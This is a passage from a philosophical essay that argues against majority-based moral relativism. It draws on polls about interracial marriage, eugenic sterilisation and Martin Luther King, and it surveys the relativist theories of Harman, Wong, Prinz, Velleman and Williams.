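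A year later, only 20% of Americans approved of interracial marriages. Approval did not pass 50% until 1997, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021).

### Right by January 1995

Majority relativism implies that the Lovings did wrong by marrying, and that the Supreme Court protected a wrong in 1967 and for almost three decades afterwards. (Whether the justices themselves acted wrongly would depend on whether most Americans approved of their ruling, which is a different question from whether they approved of the marriages.)

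Approval of interracial marriage was 48% in September 1994 and 64% in the poll of January and February 1997. If it rose steadily in between, it passed half in early January 1995. If majority approval makes something right, a Black woman and a white man who married at Christmas 1994 did something wrong and a similar couple who married at Easter 1995 did not, even though the only relevant difference was what other people thought.

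A defender could fairly reply that the point about January 1995 relies on an artificially sharp cut-off. Grammar changes gradually too, and nobody can name the day on which a mistake became standard usage. Childhood has no exact end either, but there are still children and adults. This reply doesn't help with 1958, when the 94% who disapproved were nowhere near a borderline majority.

The comparison with grammar also leaves out that people use a language to understand one another, which is why it makes sense for common usage to settle what is correct. It is much harder to see why a stranger's disapproval should make the Lovings' marriage wrong.

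### Other ways to count the same opinions

Under majority relativism, the date when interracial marriage became right also depends on what "most" means. In 1991, 48% of adults approved, 42% disapproved and 10% had no opinion, so 53% of those with an opinion approved. If the theory ignores people with no opinion, interracial marriage became right between 1983 and 1991, not between 1994 and 1997. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* distinguishes these two turning points, but majority relativism doesn't specify which one matters.

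If majority approval makes something right, the answer also depends on which group counts as the society. In 1991, approval of interracial marriage was 60% in the West, 54% in the East, 50% in the Midwest and 33% in the South. If each region is a society, the same marriage was right in California and wrong in Virginia that year. If each race is a society, spouses like the Lovings belonged to societies with opposite views, since in 1968 most Black adults approved of interracial marriage and three-quarters of white adults disapproved.

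Gallup (2026) gives a margin of error of four percentage points for a poll of about 1,000 adults. If the polls of 1991 and 1994 were about that size, more than half of Americans could already have approved of interracial marriage in either year. A relativist can say that there was a fact about what most Americans thought, even if nobody knew it. People would then have needed a bigger poll to know whether an interracial marriage was right in 1994, which is odd but not inconsistent.

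Wording is a more serious problem, because people may approve under one description and disapprove under another. Gallup's question about "non-Whites" covered marriages between white and Asian Americans, but its later question did not. Asking about the law instead of the marriage makes a much larger difference. According to HumanProgress' *Declining Racist Attitudes*, 38% of white Americans opposed laws against intermarriage in 1963, and 90% did in 2002. Gallup found in 2002 that only 60% of white adults approved of the marriages themselves. So about three in ten white Americans apparently thought such marriages should be legal but did not approve of them.

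A person can consistently disapprove of interracial marriage and oppose banning it, just as many people disapprove of adultery but would not make it a crime. But a majority relativist deciding whether Virginia wronged the Lovings has to choose between asking whether most people approved of such marriages and asking whether most people opposed the bans. Opposition to the bans probably reached a majority years before approval of the marriages did.

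### Forced sterilisation

In 1924 Virginia passed the version of its interracial marriage ban under which the Lovings were later convicted. In the same year it passed a law that let the heads of certain state institutions have inmates sterilised if the inmates had a supposedly hereditary form of "insanity or imbecility". The sterilisation law was a product of eugenics, a movement that aimed to improve the human population by controlling who had children.

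The first person Virginia chose was Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded. Officials classed her, her mother and her baby daughter as feeble-minded. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilise her in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the state could ask its best citizens to give their lives, it could demand a smaller sacrifice from people who "sap the strength of the State", and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons.

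Holmes accepted the legislature's claims about heredity almost without question. Virginia's lawyers asked the Court for the same deference in 1967. The Court had sided with the legislature in 1927 but ruled against it this time, and most people now think only the later decision was right.

The historian Alexandra Minna Stern counts 32 states that passed sterilisation laws between 1907 and 1937. Stern (2021) puts the number of people sterilised under them at about 60,000, while Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* gives almost 70,000, including about 20,000 in California. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977. Cohen's book about the Buck case describes a shift towards sterilising women after the ruling. Men had made up about 53% of those sterilised by the end of 1927, but over the next five years women made up 67% of the institutionalised people whom states sterilised, and most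 victims were poor.

A 1937 poll by *Fortune* magazine found that two-thirds of Americans supported sterilising "mental defectives", 63% supported sterilising criminals, and only 15% opposed both. A single poll with such a loaded term is weaker evidence than Gallup's long series on marriage. Someone who approved of sterilising "mental defectives" might have objected to sterilising Carrie Buck if they had met her. Still, a two-thirds majority is good evidence that most Americans supported the policy in general.

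The pollsters probably interviewed few people in institutions, but including more would have barely changed the results. The highest of these totals, which covers seven decades, is fewer than one in a thousand of the Americans alive in 1937. A rule that counts every member equally does not protect so small a group, because the majority can ignore it.

### What the experts thought

Following the agreement of educated people instead of the general public would not have avoided this error, because the two groups agreed for a long time. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* (Cheung, Schmalor and Heine, 2021) reports that 376 universities offered courses on eugenics by 1928, and that every member of the founding editorial board of the journal *Genetics* endorsed the movement in 1916. Its supporters came from the left and the right, and included the inventor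 Alexander Graham Bell and the writers H. G. Wells and George Bernard Shaw.

Experts had begun to disagree about sterilisation by the time of the *Fortune* poll. A committee of the American Neurological Association reported in 1936 that most sterilisation laws rested more on a wish to improve the human race than on "proven facts". Time's *Sterilization Flayed* summarises its recommendations. The committee found no sound scientific basis for sterilising people for immorality or defects of character, and wanted sterilisation under any law to be voluntary. But it would still have let boards of specialists recommend sterilisation in selected cases of epilepsy, schizophrenia and inherited "feeblemindedness".

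On the evidential view, the neurologists' opinion is good evidence about how far mental illness is inherited, because they had studied it, but much weaker evidence about whether a state may sterilise someone against her will. The geneticists of 1916 had no special knowledge of that moral question either, and they were also wrong about much of the biology.

Bad biology can't explain the whole moral error behind the sterilisation laws. Many eugenicists believed that a single gene caused feeble-mindedness, so a defender of idealised agreement could argue that well-informed Americans might never have approved of the laws. Some probably would not have. But Holmes's argument also depended on the moral premise that a state may take away a person's ability to have children for the public good. Even if Carrie Buck's condition had been exactly as heritable as he thought, most people today would still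 say that Virginia wronged her.

Attitudes towards eugenics became much more negative after the Second World War, when people learned what the Nazis had done in its name. Cheung and colleagues measured support among 1,350 American online workers and Canadian students and found an average of 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample was not representative, but there is little doubt that the past consensus for compulsory sterilisation was an error.

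### Opinion that rose and then fell

Approval of interracial marriage rose from 4% to 94% in 63 years without a serious setback, but moral opinion does not always move so steadily towards the truth. Opinion has changed less steadily on gay and lesbian relations, which Gallup has asked Americans about since 2001, using the words "morally acceptable or morally wrong".

| Year | Morally acceptable | Morally wrong |
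|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 40% | 53% |
| 2008 | 48% | 48% |
| 2010 | 52% | 43% |
| 2016 | 60% | 37% |
| 2022 | 71% | 25% |
| 2023 | 64% | 33% |
| 2026 | 62% | 33% |

The wording changed here too, from "homosexual behavior" in the first four polls to "homosexual relations" by 2006 and later "gay or lesbian relations", so the friendlier terms may explain some of the early rise. A change in wording does not explain the nine-point fall since 2022. Only about 750 people answered the question in 2026, with a margin of error of five points, but the fall is probably too large to be chance alone. It may still exaggerate the real decline, because it is measured from the highest reading, which is likely to have come from an unusually favourable sample. Most of the fall came in a single year, and the figure then stayed at 64% until 2025.

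Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recent decline in acceptance of same-sex relationships and marriage came from Republicans, while Democrats' and independents' views were largely stable. In 2026, Gallup also recorded new lows in the moral acceptance of birth control and gambling, so part of the latest dip may come from a broader change in how Americans answer questions about morality.

American opinion on gay relations clearly changed after 2001. Whether the change will last is a prediction, and anyone who extended the trend in 2022 would have got the next four years wrong. The same caution applies to interracial marriage, though less strongly, because approval is far higher but Gallup's latest figure is from 2021.

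Polls can't show whether the change was an improvement, because that is a moral question. Someone who thinks gay relationships are permissible will call the rise an improvement and the fall a step back. Someone who thinks they are wrong will say the opposite, even if the two agree on every number. A majority relativist can't agree with either of them, because on that theory the majority was correct in 2001, when it judged gay relations wrong, and correct again in 2010, when it judged them acceptable. If approval fell below half tomorrow, the new majority would also be correct.

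How long an opinion lasts also does not show whether it is right. Virginia punished interracial marriage from the colonial period until 1967, far longer than most Americans have approved of such marriages. In the 1930s, eugenicists could point to thirty years of growing success, with sterilisation laws in 32 states.

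## Martin Luther King and the reformer's dilemma

Majority relativism implies that the Lovings did wrong by marrying in 1958, but they mainly wanted to live together at home. A reformer sets out to change what other people think. Martin Luther King Jr., the Baptist minister who led campaigns against racial segregation in the American South, told white Southerners that a practice most of them approved of was wrong. If majority approval makes a practice right, anyone who contradicts a majority in this way is mistaken:

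1. A practice is right in a society if and only if most of its members approve of it.
2. A reformer says that a practice is wrong while most members approve of it.
3. So what the reformer says is false, and it stays false until the practice loses its majority.

This is the reformer's dilemma. Someone who agrees with the majority has nothing to reform, and someone who disagrees is wrong.

Textbook writers usually aim the argument at the view that a society's moral code determines what is right there. The American philosopher James Rachels uses King as an example in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*. He says that, on this view, a reformer may ask people to live up to their ideals but may not challenge the ideals, which are "by definition correct". In a textbook passage quoted in *Defense of Cultural Relativism* (Park, 2011), Louis Pojman wrote that reformers are "always (morally) wrong"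 if relativism is true, so William Wilberforce would have been wrong to oppose slavery. Pojman calls this "the problem of the reformer" in *A Critique of Ethical Relativism* (2001). The name "reformer's dilemma" appears in *J.P. Moreland on Relativism* (Moreland, 1997), which uses Jesus, Gandhi and King as examples. Moreland probably did not coin the name, since he writes that the problem is already "known as" that.

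Moreland concludes that a reformer is "by definition an immoral person" because the reformer's views are at odds with society's, but this does not follow. If most people approve of citizens speaking their minds, majority relativism implies that a reformer does right by speaking, even though what the reformer says is false. To apply the theory to King, one needs to know what people thought of both segregation and protesting against it.

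### What Americans thought of the protests

In July 1957, Gallup found that 60% of Americans approved of the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated buses and 33% disapproved. Approval seems to have been 27% in the South and 70% elsewhere. Majority relativism therefore implies that King was right about bus segregation if the relevant society is the United States, and wrong if it is the South.

Protesters had much less public support. In May 1961 the Freedom Riders, a group of Black and white activists, rode buses together into the South to test whether states were obeying rulings against segregated travel. A Gallup poll in the Roper Center's archive found that 22% approved of the rides and 61% disapproved. Gallup asked only the 67% of adults who had given some answer when asked who the riders were, so the poll recorded approval from about 15% of all adults and disapproval from about 41%.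 Neither group was a majority, and majority relativism counts an act as right only if a majority approves of it. On the national figures, it therefore implies that the Freedom Rides were not right, even though it also implies that segregating buses was not right.

Gallup also asked Americans to rate King on a scale from −5 to +5. In 1963, 41% rated him positively and 37% negatively, and by 1965 both figures were 45%. In August 1966, the last time Gallup asked during his life, 33% were positive and 63% negative. Gallup's *Americans Divided on Whether King's Dream Has Been Realized* (2011) attributes the low rating partly to his opposition to the Vietnam War, though his best-known speech against the war came eight months after the poll. By then he was also campaigning in the North, and that August someone hit him with a rock as he marched through a white neighbourhood in Chicago.

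His reputation recovered after his murder in 1968. When Gallup repeated the question in 2011, 94% of Americans rated him positively. According to Pew Research Center's *How public attitudes toward Martin Luther King Jr. have changed* (2023), 81% say he had a positive impact on the country and 3% a negative one.

People who rated King poorly may have thought his protests unwise rather than immoral. In May 1964, 74% told Gallup that mass demonstrations were more likely to hurt the cause of racial equality than to help it. Opinion also depended on the protest. PBS's *Despite mixed views on civil rights in 1965* (2015) reports that the public clearly sided with the voting-rights marchers at Selma, Alabama. The pollster Louis Harris found 48% for the civil rights groups and 21% for the state, though 48% is still short of a majority.

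### What King argued from jail

In April 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested King for parading without a permit. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) answered a group of clergymen who had called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely". He addressed the obvious objection that he was breaking some laws while urging Southerners to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

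King replied that people have a moral duty to obey just laws and to disobey unjust ones, and he offered several ways to tell them apart. A just law agrees with the moral law, or the law of God. A law is unjust if it "degrades human personality", as segregation does by giving one group a false sense of superiority and the other a false sense of inferiority. A law is also unjust if a majority forces a minority to obey it but does not have to obey it itself, or if the minority that must obey it had no part in making it. King pointed out that some Alabama counties with a Black majority did not have a single registered Black voter.

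King's test of whether a majority binds itself by its own law is weak on its own. Segregation laws also told white passengers where to sit, and Virginia's lawyers similarly argued that the state's ban on interracial marriage punished both spouses. Some good laws bind only a minority, such as the rule that surgeons need a licence. King needs his claim that unjust laws degrade people to explain why segregated seating is unjust and licensing surgeons is not.

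King treats exclusion from the vote as only one thing that can make a law unjust, though a defender of agreement might welcome his point about voting because it seems to make a law's justice depend on consent. If Black Alabamians had all voted on segregation and lost, the complaint that they were excluded would have disappeared, but they could still have complained that segregation degraded them.

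None of these arguments depends on how many people agreed with King or ever would. He wrote that everything Hitler did in Germany was "legal" and that he would have helped Jews there anyway. He praised the early Christians as a thermostat that changed society's customs, not a thermometer that recorded popular opinion. Near the end he predicted that "One day the South will recognize its real heroes", but he had finished arguing that segregation is unjust by then and did not use the prediction to support that argument.

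If majority relativism is true, nearly all of this reasoning was irrelevant. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, illustrates the problem by imagining a culture that burns first-born children because people believe this makes plagues less frequent. One member studies disease and discovers that the burning does nothing. If local norms alone determine what is right, her discovery has no bearing on whether the burning is right. But surely it is a reason to stop even before it has changed enough minds, which is when a majority relativist could say it will matter.

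### Replies that keep the majority standard

**A relativist can reply that King may have been asking the majority to follow its own principles.** Rachels allows for such reform, and King did appeal to the Declaration of Independence, as Douglass had in criticizing slavery. The 1957 poll supports this reply, because most Americans already opposed segregated buses. But many of the same people must have disapproved of the Freedom Riders, so the relativist has to say whether people's principles or their opinions of particular acts determine what is right. If their principles do, most Americans could have been wrong about the Freedom Riders, and majority approval of an act no longer makes it right. The reply also does not defend a reformer whose society sincerely professes racial hierarchy.

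**King also belonged to a smaller group, Black Americans, most of whom approved of him.** In May 1963, 92% of Black Americans had a favourable opinion of him, compared with 35% of white Americans. In 1966, 84% of Black adults still did, according to Madison365. A relativist can say that King was right relative to Black Americans and wrong relative to white Southerners.

Pojman objects with the example of John, a student who belongs to a racist fraternity, a university that accepts equal rights, a town that may not, and a nation that does. If each group's code is correct for its members, John both has and lacks a duty to treat Black students as equals. Park replies that an act can be right relative to one culture and wrong relative to another without contradiction, just as the driver of a moving car is moving relative to the ground and at rest relative to a passenger.

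Park is right that this removes the contradiction, but John still doesn't know how to treat his fellow students. A driver stopped for speeding can't plead that he was at rest relative to his passenger, because speed limits apply to speed relative to the road. Black and white people in Birmingham had to share buses and lunch counters, and the relativist has no reason to prefer one group's standard. Birmingham's segregationists were also a majority in their own group. When King told the clergymen that segregation was wrong, he meant that white people were wrong to impose it, not that Black people disapproved of it, which the clergymen already knew.

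The reply also doesn't cover people who dissent before they have a group. Park accepts that a culture can have any number of members, and even that people could make any act moral by founding a culture that endorses it. This would vindicate the lone reformer, but, to use Pojman's example, it would also vindicate the serial killer Ted Bundy if he had a small circle of admirers.

Perhaps a reformer is proposing a change. Someone who campaigns for a lower speed limit isn't mistaken about the present one. On this reading, King's statement that segregation was unjust meant something like "let us stop accepting segregation", which can't be false. This describes some reformers better than critics usually admit, especially reformers who introduce a new idea.

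The view that reformers propose new standards does not fit King, who said that segregation laws were already unjust and that people already had a duty to disobey them. Proposing a lower speed limit doesn't make it wrong to drive at the present one. A proposal also needs reasons in its favor. Alexander Stephens proposed a new standard too when he founded a government on racial inequality, and a majority relativist can't say that King's proposal was better except by the standard of some majority. Protagoras's distinction between better opinions and truer ones would separate King from Stephens, but only if what is better for a city doesn't depend on what most people there think is better.

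**The last reply is to accept the conclusion and add that the reformer is right relative to a later culture.** Park says that the opponents of slavery were wrong relative to the past culture and right relative to some present one. He thinks people today feel sure the reformers were right because they judge by the present culture without noticing that they do.

A claim can become true because people come to believe it. If enough depositors think a bank is about to fail, their belief may make the prediction true by causing the failure. But King did not claim that segregation would become unjust once people thought so. On Park's view, everyone King persuaded before opinion changed came to believe something that was false by their own society's standard, and they believed it for reasons unrelated to what would later make it true.

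The reply is also bad advice for someone deciding what to do in 1963. King describes a letter from a white man in Texas who said Black Americans would get equal rights eventually but thought King was in too much of a hurry. King answered that "the time is always ripe to do right", but if reform is wrong until most people accept it, the Texan was right to tell him to wait.

### Reformers and moral progress

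Critics often combine the reformer's dilemma with the separate charge that relativism makes moral progress impossible. Beckwith (1993), in *Philosophical Problems With Moral Relativism*, lists progress and reformers together among the things a relativist can't acknowledge, and Rachels discusses reform as part of the problem of progress. Park rightly answers the two charges separately.

The dilemma concerns one person and their society. The charge about progress compares a society at two times, and it arises even without a reformer. For example, American approval of working wives rose as more wives took jobs. One can ask whether the change in opinion was an improvement without deciding whether any campaigner was right in 1936.

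A relativist may therefore answer the objection about moral progress without answering the one about reformers. For example, a relativist could call the end of Southern segregation progress by the standard of today's majority and still have to say that King was wrong by the standard of the white South. Park gives up the idea of moral progress altogether. He grants that the abolition of slavery moved society towards equality, but denies that this brought it closer to a standard that is correct for every culture. Readers who accept this may still find it hard to believe that Wilberforce was wrong.

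### Which relativism the dilemma refutes

Tilley complains that both relativists and their critics confuse several theses. In *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism* (1998), he examines 24 candidates for the name "cultural relativism", including vague statements typical of ethics textbooks. In the later article, he adds that present-day anthropologists usually use the term for a method of studying a custom in its context while trying to set aside their own moral convictions. An anthropologist can use this method and still think King was right.

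Two of the theses Tilley distinguishes are easy to confuse in King's case. Under *agent relativism*, whether an act is right depends on the norms of the culture of the person who does it. Under *appraiser relativism*, whether a moral statement is true depends on the norms of the speaker's culture. Suppose the norms of King's society in 1963 condemned his protests and American norms now approve of them. An American who says today that King did right is mistaken according to agent relativism and correct according to appraiser relativism. On either view, King would have been mistaken to say so himself in 1963. Park's reply depends on something like appraiser relativism, and even then it vindicates only the people who praise King now.

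If majority relativism takes a society's norms to be whatever most members approve of, it also implies that King was wrong until most people agreed with him. Anyone who thinks King was right at the time, and not merely that people later came to agree with him, has to reject this version of relativism. The argument will not persuade a relativist who is willing to say that King was wrong.

Other relativists don't have to say that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines moral relativism in terms of a group's "traditions, convictions, or practices", which need not match what most of its members approve of. Tilley gives the example of Claire, who buys veal in a culture that approves of it and later decides that she did wrong. Agent and appraiser relativism both imply that she is now mistaken. But a relativist who holds only that no moral judgment is valid for every culture can say that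 eating veal is wrong in Claire's culture, even though its norms allow it, and that King was right about the South in 1963. Tilley doubts that this will work once the relativist spells out how culture determines what is right, because the two most natural accounts, agent and appraiser relativism, both fail. The relativist would have to find something in Southern culture that made segregation wrong even though most white Southerners approved of it.

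## How relativists account for past errors

The best-known philosophers who call themselves relativists deny that a single moral standard binds everyone. They are not majority relativists, though, because the standards they propose instead don't depend on counting opinions. So one can ask each philosopher whether slavery was wrong in a society that accepted it.

### Harman on agreements

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that morality arises when a group of people implicitly agree on how to treat one another. Harman's *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of a 1975 article, describes this as an agreement in which each person intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. Harman thought that an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another, just as a dog can be large for a chihuahua but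 not large for a dog.

This relativism applies only to what Harman calls *inner judgments*, such as the judgment that someone ought not to have done something, or that it was wrong *of them* to do it. An inner judgment implies that the person had a reason to act differently, and Harman thinks reasons come from a person's own aims and intentions. He imagines a contented employee of a company of assassins who grew up respecting its members and despising everyone else. The man has no reason of his own to spare the bank manager he is about to kill, so Harman thinks it is a misuse of language to say he ought to. One can still call him a criminal and send the police after him. Harman also finds it odd to say it was wrong of Hitler to order the murder of the Jews, because this sounds too weak. But he does not object to saying that Hitler was evil, or that what Hitler did was wrong.

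Harman's theory does not cover judgments about institutions, so anyone who accepts it can still say that slavery was unjust, in Athens or in South Carolina. Under the theory, whether it was wrong of a particular owner to hold slaves depends on the owner, because Harman assumes in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) that a moral demand applies to a person only if they accept it, or would accept it if not for ignorance of non-moral facts, a failure of reasoning, or a defect such as confusion.

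This condition covers more slaveholders than one might expect. Thomas Jefferson accepted that all men had a right to liberty, so it was presumably wrong of him to own slaves. Alexander Stephens rejected this, but he said he did so only because he thought the races unequal. If he meant it, only a factual mistake kept him from accepting the demand, so the demand applied to him too. Harman's theory also seems to imply that enslaved people had no duty to obey, because someone who works for fear of the whip has not joined an agreement, much as the Boston petitioners had argued.

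The owner who knew the facts, reasoned well and did not care escapes judgment. The philosopher Miranda Fricker raises this objection about Hitler in *Styles of Moral Relativism* (2013), saying that a morality that cannot reach evil "is no morality at all". She would ask instead whether the person's culture made the relevant moral ideas available to them. A planter in 1850 had certainly heard of abolitionists, so her version would let us judge him even if he laughed at them. Harman is probably right that rebuking such a man would have been useless, but people who now say it was wrong of him to sell a child are not trying to change his mind.

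Harman also thought that moral agreements are compromises between people of unequal power. He used this to explain why people think the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them, a ranking that suits the rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accepting such a bargain may be prudent for weaker people without giving it any moral authority over them. Suppose an enslaved man promised never to run away if his owner let him visit his wife on another plantation, and then ran away. Even if he meant the promise when he made it, hardly anyone would say he did wrong by running.

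### Wong on the limits of a true morality

David Wong holds that more than one morality can be true, but that human nature limits which ones can be. On his view, which he calls pluralistic relativism, a morality has to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish. Fricker lists some conditions he derives from this: a morality must require people to return good for good in some proportion, be justifiable to the people it governs, and help them handle disagreement constructively. Societies can meet these conditions in different ways. One might put family and community first and another individual rights, without either necessarily being mistaken.

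Wong's conditions appear to rule out Atlantic slavery. Owners took a lifetime of work and returned very little, and they could not have justified the arrangement to the people they bought. If the conditions do rule it out, no true morality permits slavery, and it was wrong in South Carolina in 1800 whatever people there thought. A lone abolitionist there would have been right at the time, so Wong's view also avoids the reformer's dilemma.

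Wong avoids the problem by giving up relativism about slavery, since his limits on acceptable moralities are the same for every society. A person can consistently be a relativist about some moral questions and not others, but it is less clear that these limits follow from the function Wong gives to morality. Athens kept slaves for centuries, and free Athenians cooperated well enough to run a city. If a morality only has to make cooperation possible, theirs was adequate. Wong needs the further condition that a morality be justifiable to everyone it governs, including slaves, and an Athenian could ask where that condition comes from. Perhaps cooperation works better when people accept its terms, but this would only show that slavery was inefficient. If people's acceptance matters for its own sake, Wong has started from a moral principle rather than from facts about what morality is for.

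"Justifiable" also needs explaining, because Aristotle believed he could justify slavery to a natural slave on the grounds that the slave would be better off. Wong could require that the justification not depend on falsehoods, which would address both Aristotle's case and Stephens's.

### Prinz on sentiment and Velleman on shared understanding

Jesse Prinz holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, that an action is wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it, and right if and only if some observer has a sentiment of approval. People's sentiments conflict, so opposite judgments can both be true, each for the person who makes it. On this view, Frederick Douglass spoke truly when he called slavery wrong, and would have done so even if every other American had approved of it, but Stephens also spoke truly when he called it right.

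Harman (1978) discusses an objection to theories of this kind that he credits to the philosopher Charles Stevenson. If each speaker's claim is true relative to that speaker, the two have not contradicted each other, any more than two people in different places who report different weather over the telephone. Yet Douglass and Stephens clearly thought that they disagreed. Prinz can say that their feelings and aims clashed, and that this clash was enough to fight a war over. But on his account, Stephens still said nothing false when he called slavery right, provided that he felt the approval he expressed.

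Prinz supports his theory with studies that link moral judgments to emotions. Such studies may show what causes the judgments, but they don't settle what makes them true. For example, fear leads many people to judge that a spider is dangerous, but whether it is depends on its venom.

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, J. David Velleman starts from the need to make sense of other people. Members of a community can live together only if they can interpret one another's actions, so they develop a shared stock of kinds of action. An ancient Athenian could free a slave, for example, but nobody in modern Athens can, because nobody there legally owns anyone. Velleman thinks that reasons for acting arise within such a shared perspective and that no reasons exist outside all such perspectives, so a morality is valid only locally. On his view, two communities with different stocks of actions cannot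 straightforwardly disagree.

Of these four theories, Velleman's seems to come closest to implying that slavery was acceptable where people accepted it. On his theory, an Athenian may have had no reason, from his community's perspective, not to buy a slave, and modern disapproval has no authority over him. The theory is harder to apply to Boston in 1773. "Felix" and the legislators he petitioned lived in the same town and used the same words for liberty and property. If they belonged to one community, its perspective already included the case against slavery.

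Fricker illustrates the problem with a story about medieval Japan, where samurai supposedly tested new swords by trying to cut a random passer-by in half. A relativist might conclude that this was right for samurai. Moody-Adams and the philosopher Mary Midgley reply that nobody can say the whole culture approved of the custom without assuming that the passers-by did too. If the relativist ignores the passers-by, relativism "sides with the strong against the weak", as Neil Levy puts it in a passage Fricker quotes.

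### Whether Atlantic slavery is too distant to judge

Bernard Williams defended a relativism that applies only to the past, which he called the *relativism of distance*. He distinguished real from notional confrontations between ways of life. A confrontation is real if a group of people could actually adopt the other way of life without losing their grip on reality. Nobody now can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontations with those ways of life are only notional. Williams thought that calling a way of life right or wrong has a point only when it helps people decide how to live, which it can't do if that way of life is not an option for them. His relativism does not excuse anyone alive today, because he thought that confrontations between present-day cultures are all real.

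On Williams's view, neither "right" nor "wrong" applies to Greek slavery, so the view does not imply that slavery was right for the Greeks. It may still allow people to call Greek slavery unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives "just or unjust" as an example of language that is out of place in notional confrontations, but Fricker points out that Williams treated injustice as an exception. She thinks he mainly objected to the moralistic demand that the Greeks should have seen slavery as people see it now.

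Taken literally, Williams's test may also place Atlantic slavery beyond our moral judgement. Someone who grew up thinking slavery an outrage could no more become a contented planter than become a samurai. Fricker argues that the test is so demanding that it excludes nearly every past outlook, which Williams did not intend. In most respects, though, the planter's world is close to ours. Charleston in 1850 had banks, newspapers and elections, and its defenders of slavery argued about property and race in terms that people still understand. Some employers still use forced labour, so condemning the planter can also help people decide what to do now. Given the purpose of the test, Atlantic slavery does not count as distant, even if it does on a literal reading.

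The test also has a strange result when a reform succeeds. In 1850, owning slaves was a real option for a white Georgian, and an abolitionist's condemnation had an obvious use. If abolition changed people so thoroughly that nobody could live as a slaveholder, condemning the slaveholders of 1850 would become inappropriate, although nothing about 1850 had changed. Williams could answer that the abolitionist's judgment was not mistaken but that repeating it no longer has any use. But then his relativism is about when moral judgments are worth making, and a realist could accept it. Fricker doubts that deciding how to live is the only use of moral judgment, because people also need it to make sense of history.

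### Judging by the assessor's standard

Prinz's theory makes the truth of a moral statement depend on the person who makes it. Another option, associated with the philosopher John MacFarlane, is to make it depend on the person who assesses it. On this *assessor relativism*, "slavery is wrong" means the same thing whoever says it, but it is true or false only as judged by some standard, and each assessor uses their own. The difference shows in how the two theories treat Stephens and Douglass:

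| Statement | By the speaker's own standard | As Stephens assesses it | As most people now assess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens: "Slavery is right" | true | true | false |
| Douglass: "Slavery is wrong" | true | false | true |

The last column gives the verdicts nearly everyone wants. "Slavery was wrong in 1800" is true as judged now, and so is what the Germantown settlers wrote in 1688, when few people agreed with them. The two men in the table also contradict each other, because no assessor with a consistent standard can count both their statements as true.

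Harman was wary of assessing other people's words in this way. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, he writes that if Jack says "I am sick", he doesn't want to count the remark as true only if he, Harman, is sick. Similarly, if Jill on Saturn says that Harman is moving, he thinks her remark can be true relative to her position even though he is sitting still on Earth. But people who learn that motion is relative stop disagreeing with Jill, while learning that Stephens had different values does not stop anyone from thinking that he was wrong. Assessor relativism describes this reaction better than a theory on which only the speaker's standard matters.

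Officially, assessor relativism gives no period's standard special authority, today's included, so Stephens's standard is as good as the modern one. But this means that an assessor relativist in Savannah in 1861 could have said, truly by his own standard, that slavery was right and that the founders had been mistaken about it. The theory would have given his verdict the same support it gives the modern one.

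A defender can reply that everyone, including realists, judges by the standard they have. This is true, and the two views differ only when people doubt themselves. A realist who says "we may be wrong about how we treat animals" means that the treatment may be wrong whatever standard anyone holds. An assessor relativist can mean that people have misapplied their own standard, or that later generations will condemn them by a different one. The first is a real but limited kind of error, and the second is only a prediction about what others will think. If the standard is whatever people now agree on, the relativist is back to the constitutive view, with people today as the group that cannot be mistaken. The relativist can avoid this by defining the standard as what assessors would accept if they were better informed, which moves the theory towards constructivism.

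### Learning that slavery was wrong

Most people think that humanity *learned* that slavery was wrong, as it learned what water is made of. Wilson, in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, an essay in the magazine The Philosopher, tries to keep this idea without accepting moral truths that hold for all time. She asks whether slavery was already wrong at the big bang, or became wrong when the first person became a slave, or when somebody first had a word for one. She also rejects the view she attributes to Prinz, that moral beliefs are only the preferences of a tribe. (She takes this to mean that moral claims are neither true nor false, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia has him say that they are true relative to someone's sentiments.)

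Wilson's solution depends on whom "we" refers to. We can say that "we" have sent a man to the moon, although the inhabitants of the London borough of Redbridge have not. In the same way, a group that includes ancient slaveholders and modern readers can have learned something that many of its members never knew. People learned about slavery through discussion, observation, protest and experiment. Wilson concludes that ancient slavery "must have been wrong", because otherwise people learned nothing from this long history about whether slavery is acceptable, which she finds plainly false.

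She does not think every moral change is learning. Some societies expect families to look after old people and others send them to care homes, and she doubts humanity could learn that one system is better.

A relativist will say that Wilson has assumed what she needed to show, since the dispute is about whether people learned something or only changed their minds. Stephens also claimed to have learned something, namely that the races were unequal. His claim was false, but to show that, one has to examine the evidence for it and the moral principle he added to it, not just decide whether to call it "learning."

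Wilson's flexible "we" also causes trouble, because whether the Aztecs were wrong to kill their captives surely can't depend on who later shared a history with the Aztecs. Williams had thought it pointless to condemn them for killing captives and eating their hearts. Wilson explains this by saying that no history connects the Aztecs with her readers, so the two groups could not have learned anything together.

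Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, argues that relativists can speak of progress without Wilson's larger "we". They have to explain how a community's accepted norms can change, and they need a standard by which the change is for the better. Sodoma thinks the first task looks hard because relativists tend to imagine communities as harmonious. Once they allow for conflict within a community, they can explain where the pressure to change comes from.

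Sodoma builds her standard of progress on Velleman's work. If people in every community need to make sense of one another, a community makes progress when its members do this better. Her model case is closing a "hermeneutical gap", a lack of shared concepts for understanding some important experience. Slavery fits this quite well. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright described running away as a disease of enslaved people and named it drapetomania. A community whose doctors need a disease to explain why anyone would flee slavery has failed to understand some of its members, and white readers of Douglass's account of his life understood them better.

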